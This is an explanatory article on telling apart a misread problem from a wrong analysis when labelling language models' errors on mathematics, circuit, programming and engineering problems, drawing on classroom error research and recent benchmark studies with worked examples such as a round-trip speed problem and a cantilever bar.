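# Telling a misunderstood problem from a wrong analysis in language models' technical answers

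## Two ways to get a technical problem wrong

Researchers test language models on problems in mathematics, engineering, science and programming by comparing each final answer with a reference answer or worked solution. The resulting score doesn't show why an answer is wrong, so evaluators often also sort the failures by where the work went wrong. A common distinction is between responses that solve a different problem from the one posed and responses that address the right problem but analyse it incorrectly.

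A school algebra problem shows the difference. A car drives the 120 miles from A to B at 60 miles per hour and returns by the same road. Its average speed over the round trip is 45 miles per hour. How fast did it go on the way back? The problem comes from MATH, a collection of problems from secondary-school to early undergraduate level. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models via Reasoning Process Error Classification* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) prints it as an example from the hardest of the collection's five levels.

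The outward leg takes 2 hours. If the return speed is x, the return takes 120/x hours, and the average speed is the whole distance over the whole time:

$$\frac{240}{2 + 120/x} = 45$$

Multiplying out gives 240 = 90 + 5400/x, so 5400/x = 150 and x = 36.

Five other responses, all invented for illustration, go differently. One has the same equation and next line but computes 240 − 90 as 160, which gives 5400/160, or 33.75. This is a calculation slip, an arithmetic or algebraic mistake made after a correct setup. The setup is the step from the problem's words to equations, a model or an algorithm.

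Another response restates the problem correctly but writes the return time as x/120 instead of 120/x. It then solves 240/(2 + x/120) = 45 without arithmetic errors and gets x = 400. The response has the right distances, speeds and unknown, but its equation is wrong. This is a wrong analysis, in which a response addresses the problem posed but represents it with a wrong equation, principle, assumption or method.

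The question asked for a speed. A response that treats the task as finding how long the return took, and ends at 3 hours 20 minutes, contains no mathematical mistake, because the return did take 10/3 hours. This is a misunderstood problem, meaning that the response works on a different problem from the one posed. "How long did the return take?" is its substitute problem, the one its answer would be correct for. The verdict depends on the working. If the response had defined x as the return speed, found that 120/x = 10/3 and stopped there, the same answer would look more like a failure of reporting, because the analysis would be sound and address the right problem but end with the wrong quantity.

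The oddest of the five responses misreads the problem but still reaches the correct answer, 36. It treats the 120 miles as the length of the whole round trip, so each leg is 60 miles and the outward leg takes one hour. Solving 120/(1 + 60/x) = 45 then gives x = 36. The misreading doesn't change the answer because the distance cancels. For legs of any length d, the average speed is 2d/(d/60 + d/x), which reduces to 2/(1/60 + 1/x). A grader with only the answer key would mark this response correct, but if the question had been how long the whole journey took, the same misreading would have halved the answer.

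The remaining answer, 30, is tempting and comes from averaging the two speeds and solving (60 + x)/2 = 45. It is wrong, since a return at 30 miles per hour takes 4 hours, and 240 miles in 6 hours is 40 miles per hour. It is unclear whether the response misunderstands "average rate" or reads the condition correctly and applies a bad formula. The response fits both labels as defined, so it can stay unclassified for now.

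Sorting these responses into failures of reading, setup, calculation and reporting required their working as well as their final answers, since two of them gave the same answer, 36. Language models usually write out some working before or with the answer. This is the main evidence used by a labeller, the person or model that assigns an error category to a response. Labellers work from an error scheme, a list of categories with definitions and rules for choosing among them. A language model that labels or grades responses is called an LLM judge (LLM stands for "large language model"). Its task can be simple. Yoshida and colleagues used a judge to decide whether an answer that differed from the key in form, such as −√2 + 1 instead of 1 − √2, was equivalent to it, and they checked by hand the answers that the judge accepted. Both labels, as defined above, describe the written response and do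 not require a claim about what went on inside the model.

### Where the stages come from

The stages are much older than language models. Pólya (1945), in *How to Solve It*, gave students and teachers four steps: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry it out, and look back. The first step opens with three questions: "What is the unknown? What are the data? What is the condition?" For the car, the unknown is the return speed, the data are 120 miles, 60 miles per hour and 45 miles per hour, and the condition is that 45 is the average over the whole trip. The response that ends at 3 hours 20 minutes has the wrong unknown, and the misread 36 has a wrong datum. The upside-down fraction behind 400 belongs to the second step, which connects the data with the unknown. Looking back should have caught that error, because 400 miles per hour is implausible for a car.

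Pólya meant his steps as advice for people solving a problem, not as a way to sort failures afterwards. In a foreword to Pólya's book, the mathematician Ian Stewart remarks that in practice the steps get mixed up and run in parallel, with each discovery changing the plan.

Newman, a lecturer in reading education, took the step from advice to diagnosis in 1977, when she published an analysis of schoolchildren's errors. Clements (1980) describes the design in *Analyzing Children's Errors on Written Mathematical Tasks*. Newman gave a 40-item test to 917 sixth-grade pupils in 19 Melbourne schools, and she and her assistants then interviewed 124 of the weakest. The interviewer first had the pupil retry the failed question without help, then made five requests: read the question aloud, say what it asks, say how you will find the answer, explain the work as you do it, and write the answer down.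 Each request tests one stage, which Newman named, in order, reading, comprehension, transformation, process skills and encoding. The interviewer recorded the error under the first stage the pupil failed. *A Revaluation of Newman's Error Analysis* mentions that many teachers in New South Wales renamed transformation "mathematising", perhaps the better word for what engineers and programmers would call setup.

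Some of the cases in Clements fall clearly on one side of the line or the other. One question said that Sam went to bed at ten to nine and John went fifteen minutes later, and asked for John's bedtime. A pupil answered "15", explaining that the question said fifteen minutes later. He could read every word but did not understand what he had to find (comprehension). Another question showed twelve children and asked how many of 24 sweets each would get if all got the same number. A pupil who knew what he had to find divided 24 by 12, got 2, took this to mean two twelves, and multiplied them to get 144 (transformation). A third pupil answered the same question with "one", because he would give each child one sweet and keep twelve. The marker counted this as wrong, but Clements thought it was correct, since nothing in the wording required him to hand out all the sweets. Such errors lie with the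 question and its answer key, and anyone using a scheme without a category for them will attribute them to the solver.

Newman's interviews covered 3,002 errors. Clements later collected a comparable set from seventh-graders, using a different 36-item test, and separated low from average achievers. The figures are percentages of each group's errors.

| Stage of first breakdown | Newman: 124 low achievers, grade 6 | Clements: 92 low achievers, grade 7 | Clements: 92 average achievers, grade 7 |
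|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| Comprehension | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| Transformation | 12 | 28 | 28 |
| Process skills | 26 | 24 | 23 |
| Encoding | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Carelessness or motivation | 25 | 21 | 38 |

The result that caught teachers' attention was that nearly half of the errors in Newman's sample came before any calculation. The split of those errors between reading and analysis is less stable. Reading and comprehension together account for 24% of the low achievers' errors in grade 7 and 9% of the average achievers', while transformation accounts for 28% in both groups. The split also depends on the choice of questions. By Newman's count, only 16 of her 40 items called for any transformation, and on those 16 its share was 25%, about double the figure in the table. *Implications of Newman Research for the Issue of "What Is Basic in School Mathematics?"* (Ellerton and Clements,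 1992) compares five later studies from Papua New Guinea, India, Malaysia and Thailand, all of which used Newman's categories. Comprehension ranged from 21% to 60% of errors and transformation from 8% to 40%. So even when studies use the same categories, the share of errors that are misreadings depends on who is solving the problems and which test they take.

The rule of first breakdown also hides later errors, because giving an answer a single label means choosing which error to count. Casey, who adapted the method for problems with several steps, had his interviewers help pupils past each mistake and then watch for the next. Clements reports that in 38% of the cases where a pupil had given a wrong answer, the pupil made three or more errors on the way to a solution.

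The interviews averaged two hours each, but Clements thought them worth the trouble because he had a low opinion of studies that relied on written scripts. In his example, a child is asked what time it was 115 minutes before 1.00 p.m. and writes "11.55". Perhaps the child correctly converted 115 minutes to 1 hour 55, took off the hour to reach 12.00, and then attached the leftover 55 to the hour before. Many other explanations are possible, and Clements calls inference from the written answer alone little more than guesswork. A model's visible reasoning gives a labeller much more evidence than a bare answer like "11.55", though it is still a script and not an interview.

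The clearest precursor to the idea of a substitute problem is a psychology experiment. *The role of understanding in solving word problems* (Cummins, Kintsch, Reusser and colleagues, 1988) examined whether children's wrong answers to arithmetic stories were correct for the problems as the children had understood them. The children recalled each problem, either before or after solving it, and supplied the final question for unfinished problems. The study also included a computer simulation of a child solving such problems. Children who solved a problem correctly tended to recall its structure accurately and to supply a fitting question. The errors were, in the paper's phrase, "correct solutions to miscomprehended problems".

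*The Real Story Behind Story Problems* (Koedinger and Nathan, 2004) gives some figures from that study, in which first-graders worked on 18 types of one-step problem, both as stories and as bare sums. In one story, Mary has 6 marbles, John has 2, and the question is how many fewer John has. Only 27% of answers were right, against 100% for 6 − 2, so the subtraction itself was not the difficulty. The answer "2" would be correct if the question were how many marbles John has. Repeating a number from the text in this way is one of two typical errors that the psychologist Elsbeth Stern describes in a discussion of the study. The other is adding where the story calls for subtracting, or the reverse. In both cases, she writes, the child mentally rearranges the problem so that the text fits the error.

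That last observation could mean that a child misremembered the story and therefore solved it wrongly, or solved it wrongly and then remembered a story to match. Taking some of the recalls before any solving was a sensible precaution, since the children did not yet have an answer that could affect their memory. In the simulation, Cummins and colleagues reproduced the children's error patterns by changing the program's strategies for understanding language rather than its knowledge of how sets combine. This shows that faulty comprehension is enough to generate such errors, but not that it generated all of them. These were also one-step problems for six- and seven-year-olds, which leave little room for a wrong analysis. The argument needs more care with harder material, because someone with enough patience can invent a problem to fit almost any numerical answer. A substitute problem is useful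 to a labeller only if a reader could plausibly have taken it from the text.

Solvers can misunderstand a problem's symbols as well as its words. Koedinger and Nathan found that beginning algebra students did better on simple story problems than on the matching equations, and they attribute this to trouble understanding the symbols. Clements saw something similar with a cake cut into quarters. When one piece was gone, 98 of 126 pupils could say what fraction remained, while 57 of the same pupils could work out 1 − ¼. Wording can also affect the analysis. In an experiment by Hudson, cited by Koedinger and Nathan, nursery-school children heard about 5 birds and 3 worms. When asked how many more birds than worms there were, 17% answered correctly; when asked how many birds would not get a worm, 83% did. Koedinger and Nathan's explanation is that the second phrasing prompts an easier method,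 matching birds with worms and counting the leftovers. If so, an answer that improves after rewording does not prove that the solver had misread the original.

### Why evaluators want to know

Teachers took up Newman's categories because different errors seemed to call for different help. Clements analysed the errors of two eighth-grade boys who had both scored 22 out of 36. Ten of John's fourteen errors occurred in reading, comprehension or transformation. Six of Charles's were in process skills, and the other eight were careless, which Clements calls "just another way of saying we don't know why". Practice in arithmetic might have helped Charles, but it would not have corrected most of John's errors.

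Evaluators of language models reason in much the same way. If a model keeps solving substitute problems, the first things to try are clearer wording and prompts that help it read the problem correctly. If its analysis is wrong, clearer wording should make little difference, and the model more likely needs knowledge it lacks, further training, or a tool. Yoshida and colleagues, for example, add a prompt reminder to extract every condition in the text, and they suggest calculators and computer algebra systems for slips in calculation. The distinction also matters to users, because someone who asked for a speed and received a time can ask again more plainly, while someone who notices x/120 in the working has a reason to distrust the model's other answers about rates.

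There is little classroom evidence on how reliably an error's label identifies the right remedy. Clements describes an experiment by Chamberlain and Munro with 52 children who had difficulty with transformation. One child from each matched pair, chosen at random, received ten hours of training in transformation over ten weeks. The trained children then did significantly better on word problems than the others, but a year later the difference was no longer statistically significant. Clements mentions no group that spent the same ten hours on something else, such as reading, so the gain may have come as much from the extra teaching as from matching the training to the label.

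He also warns against assuming that pupils who share a label need the same lesson. Marriott examined 2,826 pupils' written answers to 940 − 586, a bare subtraction with hardly anything to misread, and found two hundred different answers, including the correct one.

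## Misunderstanding the problem

One problem in the MATH dataset asks for the smallest number of eggs a friend could have, given that there are at least 200 and that one is left over whether they are packed in boxes of 12 or boxes of 13. The number must be one more than a multiple of 156, and the first such number above 200 is 313. Yoshida and colleagues print a response to this problem from Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in 2024. The response gets as far as the multiple of 156 but answers 157, which is below the required 200.

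The arithmetic is correct, and 157 would be the right answer if the problem replaced "at least 200 eggs" with the condition that the friend fills at least one box. This suggests that a labeller should call the problem misunderstood only if they can state a different problem that the response answers correctly, and can point to the words, symbols or part of a figure that the model misread. Here the different problem is the egg problem with the weaker condition, and the misread words are "at least 200 eggs".

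A labeller must point to the words that were misread, so they can't explain an error with a far-fetched version of the problem. The equation that gave 400 miles per hour would fit a problem in which the return trip takes longer the faster the car goes, but nothing in the wording of the car problem suggests that reading.

Finding misread words is not enough to show that the misreading caused a wrong answer. A response can restate a condition badly and still use it properly in its equations, or misread a phrase and then go wrong for another reason. Suppose a response to the egg problem overlooks the lower limit of 200 and also miscalculates 12 times 13 as 146, so it answers 147. That answer is wrong with or without the limit. Once the labeller corrects the multiplication, the answer becomes 157, which confirms the misreading and shows that the response contained two errors.

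### Forms of misreading

Misreadings differ in which part of the problem they change. In the table below, the egg response and the hardware design that compares the wrong bits are real. The design comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which collected faulty circuit designs written by language models. The circle problem is from MATH. The remaining problems and responses are invented.

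| Form | Problem posed | Response | Substitute problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity sought | Find the radius of the circle 9x² − 18x + 9y² + 36y + 44 = 0 (1/3) | 2/3 | Find the diameter |
| Condition dropped | Find the smallest number of eggs, given at least 200 (313) | 157 | The same, with no lower limit |
| Condition added | How many three-digit codes can you make from the digits 1 to 5? (125) | 60 | The same, using no digit twice |
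| Condition misread | Mark each bit that differs from its left neighbour | Compares each bit with its right neighbour | The same, with "right" for "left" |
| Figure misread | Find the current when 9 V and 3 V batteries, drawn facing the same way, drive a 6 Ω resistor in series (2 A) | 1 A | The same, with one battery reversed |
| Output requirement missed | Print YES or NO | Prints True or False | The same decision, in any format |

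The test is harder to apply when the response adds a condition, because the question contains no words stating it. A labeller can still point to the phrase where a reader might assume the condition. For example, "from the digits 1 to 5" could suggest five numbered tiles, each usable only once. If the wording really allows both readings, the question is at fault, as it was with the twelve children and their sweets.

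Missing an output requirement barely changes the problem, and whether it counts as an error depends on how the answer is marked. A program that checks for the exact text "YES" will reject "True", while a person might accept it.

### A count from mathematics

Yoshida and her colleagues at NTT, a Japanese telecoms company, have published a detailed count of such errors. They ran Llama-3.3-70B once on each of the 5,000 problems in MATH's test set and discarded responses that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. That left 583 problems with wrong answers, 282 of them from the hardest of the five levels. They took broad categories from earlier studies, leaving out subject-specific ones such as geometry errors, then read the responses and grouped similar errors by hand into 21 classes.

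| Category | Cases | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | 185 | 69 misread figures, tables or graphs; 53 ignored conditions; 31 added conditions; 27 misinterpreted conditions; 5 misread ranges, quantities or comparisons |
| Logic and reasoning | 230 | 77 inappropriate theorems; 57 invalid inferences; 38 wrong choices among candidate answers; 58 in five smaller classes |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 | 61 numerical errors; 39 algebraic errors; 31 miscounts; 4 errors of size or order |
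| Mathematical concepts | 32 | 19 misremembered theorems or formulas; 13 confused concepts |
| Other | 52 | 37 correct conclusions followed by a wrong final value; 15 faulty reference answers or acceptable responses |

The counts add up to 634 because a problem can fall in several classes, so problem understanding accounts for 29% of the labels.

The largest class of misreadings, the 69 that involve figures, should be interpreted with care. Llama-3.3-70B accepts only text, and MATH supplies its figures as drawing code, so the model had to work out the picture from coordinates and commands. A person who got the same problem wrong would normally have seen the drawing. Without these 69 cases, the problem-understanding category falls to 116, below arithmetic and algebra, and ignored conditions become its most common form.

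Some of the reasoning errors also depend on the problem's wording. If an equation has two solutions and the problem asks for the positive one, a response that picks the negative one has chosen the wrong candidate, possibly because it ignored a condition. Yoshida and colleagues similarly link their most common class, inappropriate theorems, to the ignored and added conditions, since in all of these the response loses track of what the problem does and does not guarantee.

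### Reading a circuit diagram

In circuit analysis, the diagram contains much of the problem. In *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 83 problems from an undergraduate course, with any diagrams supplied as images. The model solved 66, and the researchers recorded 18 causes for the 17 failures: six sources read with reversed polarity, two misread connections between components, five wrong current directions and five errors in the circuit analysis itself.

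Errors in current direction are hard to classify. Chen and colleagues call them reasoning errors in their summary, but try to fix them as if Gemini had misread the diagram, with a prompt that makes it describe where each arrow points. Both views are reasonable, since Gemini might misread an arrow's direction, or read it correctly and then give the current the wrong sign in an equation.

Their later error analysis handles this with two categories. Circuit recognition covers misreadings of the diagram, including its arrows and connections. Circuit understanding covers responses that describe the diagram correctly but misinterpret it while solving. In their example, a response may correctly record that a mesh current (a current the solver imagines circulating round one loop of the circuit) runs anticlockwise, then take it the wrong way through one branch of that loop.

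They applied these categories to the failures that remained after a longer procedure. Separate software first crops each voltage or current source from the diagram, and Gemini identifies the source's polarity from the cropped image. Gemini then solves the problem from a written description of the circuit, and the circuit simulator ngspice solves it from the same description. If the answers differ, the system tries again and eventually asks a person for help.

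| Cause of remaining failures | First textbook, printed diagrams | First textbook, hand-drawn diagrams | Second textbook, printed diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit recognition | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Misread graph | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Circuit understanding | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Recognition errors generally pass the substitute-problem test, and problem 8.4-1 is an unusually clear case. Gemini described the wrong circuit and solved it, and the simulator, given the same description, produced the same answer. This agreement in effect confirmed that Gemini's answer was correct for a different circuit. Comparing the description with the diagram completes the test by showing which part Gemini misread.

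Errors of circuit understanding would usually fail the test for a misunderstood problem, despite their name. For example, a response that reverses the direction of the mesh current in just one of its equations has not solved any single circuit correctly, so it counts as a wrong analysis under the definitions used here.

Recognition errors account for 19 of the 33 failures in the table, partly because of the procedure itself. The simulator does its own analysis, so it tends to expose errors in Gemini's, but a mistake in the circuit's description affects both, so misreadings are more likely to remain. The procedure does offer some evidence about the original polarity errors. Once Gemini had the small images, none of its first attempts failed because of a reversed source, and it solved 71 problems on the first attempt, up from 66.

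A model can misread a figure and still answer correctly. In one of the 83 problems, Gemini got the connections wrong, but the text also stated that the two sources and the resistor were in series, and its answer was correct. Text can also mislead a model. In *EEE-Bench*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024) added false captions to electrical engineering problems and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 7.79% in accuracy because it tended to follow the caption over the image. When the problems had no false captions, they attributed 26.5% of GPT-4o's errors to image perception and more than half to reasoning.

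### Programs that meet the wrong specification

A programming problem comes as a specification, a description of what the program must do. A model that misreads it can write a program that works but solves a different problem. *BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from a programming contest. The player starts with a sequence of whole numbers and may erase the number in position i if it is not divisible by i + 1. The problem is to determine whether the player can erase the whole sequence.

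The statement does not specify whether the remaining numbers move up after each deletion, but in the intended game they do. Given the sequence [1, 3], the player can erase the 1 because it is not divisible by 2. The 3 then moves to position 1, where the player can erase it for the same reason, so the answer is YES. If the numbers kept their original positions, the 3 would stay in position 2, where the player could not erase it because it is divisible by 3, and the answer would be NO.

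A program that keeps the original positions will fail a test on [1, 3], but the failed test alone isn't enough to tell why. Another program could follow the intended rule but only ever try to erase the last number. It would stop at the 3 in position 2, which is divisible by 3, and also print NO. That error is a wrong analysis, because the program uses the right rule with a bad algorithm.

These two programs also agree on every other input, because erasing from the end never moves the numbers that remain. No set of tests could distinguish the misreading from the bad algorithm, so a labeller would have to look at the code or the working. Passing tests would not help much, since both programs correctly answer YES on the two sample cases that Xu and colleagues quote, [1, 2, 3] and [7, 7].

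Sometimes the specification is at fault. Zhang and colleagues describe a hardware task in which the first instruction is to build a circuit that detects any change in a signal, and a later one is to capture only changes from 0 to 1. The reference design detects any change, so a model that followed the later instruction failed the test. The researchers classified the failure as a misinterpretation of the specification. Someone who saw only the failed test would blame the model for a contradiction in the question.

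Their way of dividing errors also makes misinterpretation a very broad category. They examined 306 faulty designs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and asked whether each error would probably persist if the model wrote the same design in a familiar language such as Python. They classed errors that would persist as misinterpretation and attributed the rest to poor knowledge of Verilog. Most errors fell under misinterpretation, but this category also includes errors caused by poor knowledge of circuits. For example, one task asked for a storage element that updates on both the rising and the falling edge of a clock signal. The model's design addressed that task by storing a value on each edge, but its method was wrong because it combined the two values with a logical OR instead of choosing between them according to the clock.

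Several methods try to find and repair misreadings automatically, using different kinds of evidence. *Fixing Large Language Models' Specification Misunderstanding for Better Code Generation* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023) introduces muFix, which checks the model's reading of the specification before the model writes the final code. The model first explains how a sample input leads to the expected output given in the specification. Because the model can see that output, a wrong explanation can still end with the right value. muFix therefore hides the output and asks the model to work it out from the explanation. If the result differs from the expected output, the model has to revise the explanation.

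One example in the muFix paper asks for the sum of a number's digits, written in binary. For 1000, the digits add up to 1, which is also 1 in binary. A reader could instead convert 1000 to binary first and add those digits, which gives 6. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, identified the words "digits", "binary" and "sum" but not how they were related. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, it solved 73.8% unaided and 90.2% with muFix. Without the step that checks and revises the explanation of the task, it solved 81.1%.

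These results concern an old model, but the method's weakness would apply to a newer one. A model can understand the rule and still make a mistake when applying it to the sample, which muFix would treat as a misunderstanding. The method can also miss a real misunderstanding, because a few samples may fit more than one reading of the problem, as they do in the erasing game.

*Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (Tian and Chen, 2025) presents a later method, Specine, which works backwards from the code. If a program fails any test, Specine treats the failure as a possible misreading of the specification. A language model then describes what the program does, from the code alone, and Specine compares that description with the original specification. The description is close to a written substitute problem, but any bug in the program will also appear in it as a requirement.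 For example, the program that only tries the last number might be described as requiring players to erase from the end, a rule nobody would get from the statement of the game.

BeSpec, Xu and colleagues' method, does more to separate the two explanations. It predicts specific behaviours from the specification, such as whether numbers move up after a deletion, and runs several candidate programs to check for them. If the programs behave differently, it first checks whether the original problem requires the behaviour. It then checks whether the mismatch comes from an unclear, missing or incorrect clause in its version of the specification, or from a programming error that better wording would not have prevented. It rewrites the specification only if a clause is at fault. After this process, most of the remaining failures were programs that did not follow the specification, because of faulty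 logic, crashes or running out of time. One would expect this if the rewriting had removed many misreadings, though a language model made both the diagnoses and the final classification.

Misunderstandings of explicit requirements made up about one in seven of the problems identified in *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which examined 813 programs that failed their tests. The programs came from three models built to reason at length: OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. People with programming experience compared each model's visible reasoning with the requirement, the reference code and the error messages. They traced 53.6% of the problems to the prompt, which left out details or context, and 40.1% to the reasoning. Of the reasoning problems, 35.8% were misunderstandings of explicit requirements and 59.7% were failures to recognise implicit ones,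 such as how to handle extreme inputs.

The boundary between explicit and implicit requirements is less firm than those figures make it look. One example of a missed implicit requirement is a program that fails to create a folder before writing a file into it. The prompt says to create any folders needed, so by the forms set out above, the response dropped a stated condition. In another 56 of the 813 cases, the labellers found nothing wrong with the reasoning.

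When a specification leaves something out, the model usually has to fill the gap or ask. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) tests this by removing details from complete requirements. In one task, the removed sentence guarantees that a stack of cards always contains at least one card. The model writes correct code from the full version, but without that sentence it writes incorrect code and does not ask about the missing condition. This error is better described as a wrong guess about what the requester wanted than as a misreading, since the sentence the model needed was no longer there.

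In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) asked 72 participants to fill gaps in specifications while writing and revising Python programs with a language model. Lightly structuring the specification reduced failures on hidden tests by 8.7%, while spelling out constraints, edge cases, tie-breaking rules and error handling reduced them by 47.2%. Some of that larger reduction probably came from preventing wrong guesses about the task, but people who work out every edge case also do part of the analysis for the model.

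## Analysing a correctly read problem wrongly

A labeller who calls a response a wrong analysis claims that the response shows a correct reading of the givens, constraints and goal, but uses an equation, principle, assumption or method that is wrong for that problem. Both claims need evidence. Without evidence of a correct reading, the label would cover any error that nobody could trace to a misread word.

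An invented problem from structural engineering can show the difference. A wall rigidly holds one end of a horizontal steel bar, which sticks out 2 m. The bar weighs 400 N, spread evenly along its length, and a 600 N load hangs from its free end. The bar's second moment of area, I, which measures how strongly the shape of its cross-section resists bending, is 10⁻⁶ m⁴. The task is to find how far the free end sags.

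The question leaves out one number, the stiffness of steel (its Young's modulus, E), which is about 200 GPa. That makes EI 200,000 N m². For a bar of length L held at one end, a load P at the free end causes a sag of PL³/3EI there, and an evenly spread weight W adds WL³/8EI:

$$\frac{600 \times 2^3}{3 \times 200{,}000} + \frac{400 \times 2^3}{8 \times 200{,}000} = 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.010 \text{ m}$$

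The free end sags by 10 mm.

Suppose a response notes that the bar's weight is evenly spread, then replaces it with a single 400 N force at the midpoint. This gives the correct turning moment at the wall, 600 × 2 + 400 × 1 = 1,600 N m, but the wrong sag, because sag depends on how the weight is distributed along the bar and not just on where its centre lies. The response gets 1.67 mm instead of 2 mm for the weight's contribution, and 9.67 mm in total. This is a wrong analysis because the response has the right bar, forces and goal but applies a principle that doesn't hold for sag.

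### Evidence of a correct reading

Many responses start by listing the givens, but this is weak evidence that the model read the problem correctly, because it can copy "weight 400 N, evenly spread" from the question and never use it. A result that isn't in the question is better evidence. For example, a model could hardly arrive at 1,600 N m without having the size and position of both forces right.

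The evidence also has to concern the part of the problem in dispute. A correct moment at the wall doesn't show whether the response is calculating the sag at the free end or halfway along. A response that doesn't restate the problem may still show a correct reading if its equations put every given in the right place.

There is some evidence that a model's restatement of a problem reveals little about the rest of its answer. In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026) had models solve engineering problems in eight set stages, starting with a description of the problem, and used an LLM judge to score each stage. Scores for the description barely correlated with scores for the final answer (0.06), while scores for the algebra correlated strongly with them (0.69). Copying from the problem statement would explain the low correlation, but it could also arise if nearly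 all the descriptions were adequate, because their scores would then vary little.

### One bar, seven responses

The bar problem can go wrong in other ways that a labeller might confuse with a wrong analysis.

| What the response does | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the bar's weight with a force at the midpoint | 9.67 mm | Wrong analysis: principle that doesn't apply |
| Notes the bar's weight but calls it negligible | 8 mm | Wrong analysis: unjustified assumption |
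| Uses 70 GPa, the stiffness of aluminium | 28.6 mm | Missing fact |
| Works out 2³ as 6 | 7.5 mm | Calculation slip |
| States the right formula, then writes the cube as `2^3` in Python | 1.25 mm | Faulty implementation |
| States that the 600 N load hangs from the middle of the bar | 4.5 mm | Misunderstood problem |
| Gives 8 mm and never mentions the bar's weight | 8 mm | Probably a misunderstood problem |

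When a response is only missing a fact, its method is sound and correcting one value fixes the answer. The distinction is less clear when the missing fact is a formula. If a response misremembers WL³/8EI as WL³/6EI, its equation is wrong, so its analysis is wrong by the definition above. One reason to treat a misremembered formula differently from a missing value is that a solver can derive the formula from the theory of bending, but can't derive the stiffness of steel from anything in the question.

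A faulty implementation is code that doesn't correctly carry out a sound plan. For example, a model that plans to cube 2 might write `2^3` in Python, which gives 1 because `^` is bitwise XOR, not exponentiation. A labeller can identify this error easily if the response also includes the plan in words, but otherwise has to infer the plan from the faulty code.

When a model doesn't know a programming language well, its code may not show its plan for solving the problem at all. *CangjieBench* (2026) tests models on Cangjie, a language with relatively little training material. The weaker models failed mostly because they wrote syntax from other languages, and the researchers attribute their low scores to this rather than to "an algorithm they cannot find".

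A labeller needs to check how much an assumption changes the answer. Neglecting the bar's weight removes a fifth of the calculated sag. If the bar had weighed 4 N, the same assumption would have removed only 0.02 mm, and engineers would normally make it. The correct solution also assumes that the wall is perfectly rigid and ignores a small extra sag from shear. A labeller who only looks for assumptions missing from the answer key will therefore mark down some good engineering.

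### How engineering studies divide the errors

*Capabilities of Large Language Models in Control Engineering* (Kevian, Syed and colleagues, 2024) examines an early set of such failures. Control engineers design systems that hold a speed, temperature or position at a chosen value. The researchers collected 147 undergraduate problems, 26 of them with graphs or diagrams, and named the set ControlBench. A panel of human experts marked answers from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, all long superseded.

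Researchers sorted the failures of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus into seven types. The biggest obstacle was faulty reasoning for GPT-4 and calculation for Claude 3 Opus. Both models also had trouble reading graphs. The tally covers only the errors that remained after the researchers asked the models to check their wrong answers, which raised Claude's score from 86 to 101 and GPT-4's from 67 to 70. It therefore leaves out many errors that Claude could fix when asked to check.

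In one worked case, the problem asks for the settings of a cruise control that holds a car at 29 metres per second on changing slopes. The researchers added a requirement that the speed overshoot its target by less than 1%. Claude 3 Opus converted this limit into a minimum damping ratio, a measure of how quickly oscillations die away, and chose its settings accordingly. The conversion is standard, but this controller adds a "zero", a term in the system's equation that causes additional overshoot. Claude's use of the limit shows that it understood the requirement, but its rule was wrong for this system, so the response meets both parts of the definition. The response also contained a calculation error. When the researchers told the model to think about zeros, it found settings that met the limit.

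In another problem, the task is to find how a system's output changes over time when its input jumps from 0 to 1. The correct answer is 1 + e⁻²ᵗ, but Claude 3 Opus answered 2 − 2e⁻²ᵗ because it left the input out of the calculation. When told to fix the answer, it included the input but then split a fraction incorrectly and got 2 − 2e⁻²ᵗ again. The final answers alone would not reveal that the first error was in the analysis and the second in the algebra.

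ControlBench also has a case in which a wrong choice of method looks like a missing fact. The problem asks for a simplified model of a system and states that the system's DC gain, the steady output per unit of constant input, is 5. Claude 3 Opus answered correctly. When the researchers deleted the gain from the problem, Claude switched to another method and got 6.159 where it needed 5, although it could have found the gain by dividing two numbers in the equation, 505 and 101. When told to use the DC gain but not given its value, Claude calculated it correctly. It could evidently find the number but chose a wrong method when the wording didn't point to the right one. Kevian and colleagues also found that Claude could fail on a similar problem with or without the hint.

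Design tasks make the causes of failure harder to separate because they have no single correct answer. In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced EngDesign, which has 101 tasks from nine engineering fields. Programs and simulators test whether each design meets its requirements. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the time. The researchers examined the failures of three other models by hand and allowed several labels per failure. The figures below are percentages of each model's labels.

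| Category | Definition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Lacks knowledge needed to interpret or solve the task | 31.9 | 30.7 |
| Constraint violation | Design breaks a stated constraint | 31.9 | 36.0 |
| Over-reliance on prior knowledge | Applies a memorised pattern or textbook solution without adapting it | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Hallucination | Invents equations, parameters or designs | 12.4 | 13.2 |
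| Computation | Miscalculates despite a correct method | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Other | | 1.7 | 2.6 |

For the third model, o4-mini, over-reliance accounted for 18.8% of labels and computation for 9.0%. Calculation was evidently a minor problem for all three models, but these categories can't show how many of the other errors came from misunderstanding the problem and how many from analysing it wrongly. Domain-knowledge errors, as defined, include mistakes in both interpreting and solving a problem. The constraint-violation label identifies a flaw in the design but not its cause. If a task asks for a bar that sags by no more than 5 mm and the model proposes the bar described above, it may have overlooked the limit, or it may have used a wrong formula that gave a sag of 4 mm. It may also have found no design that met every requirement and offered the best one it had.

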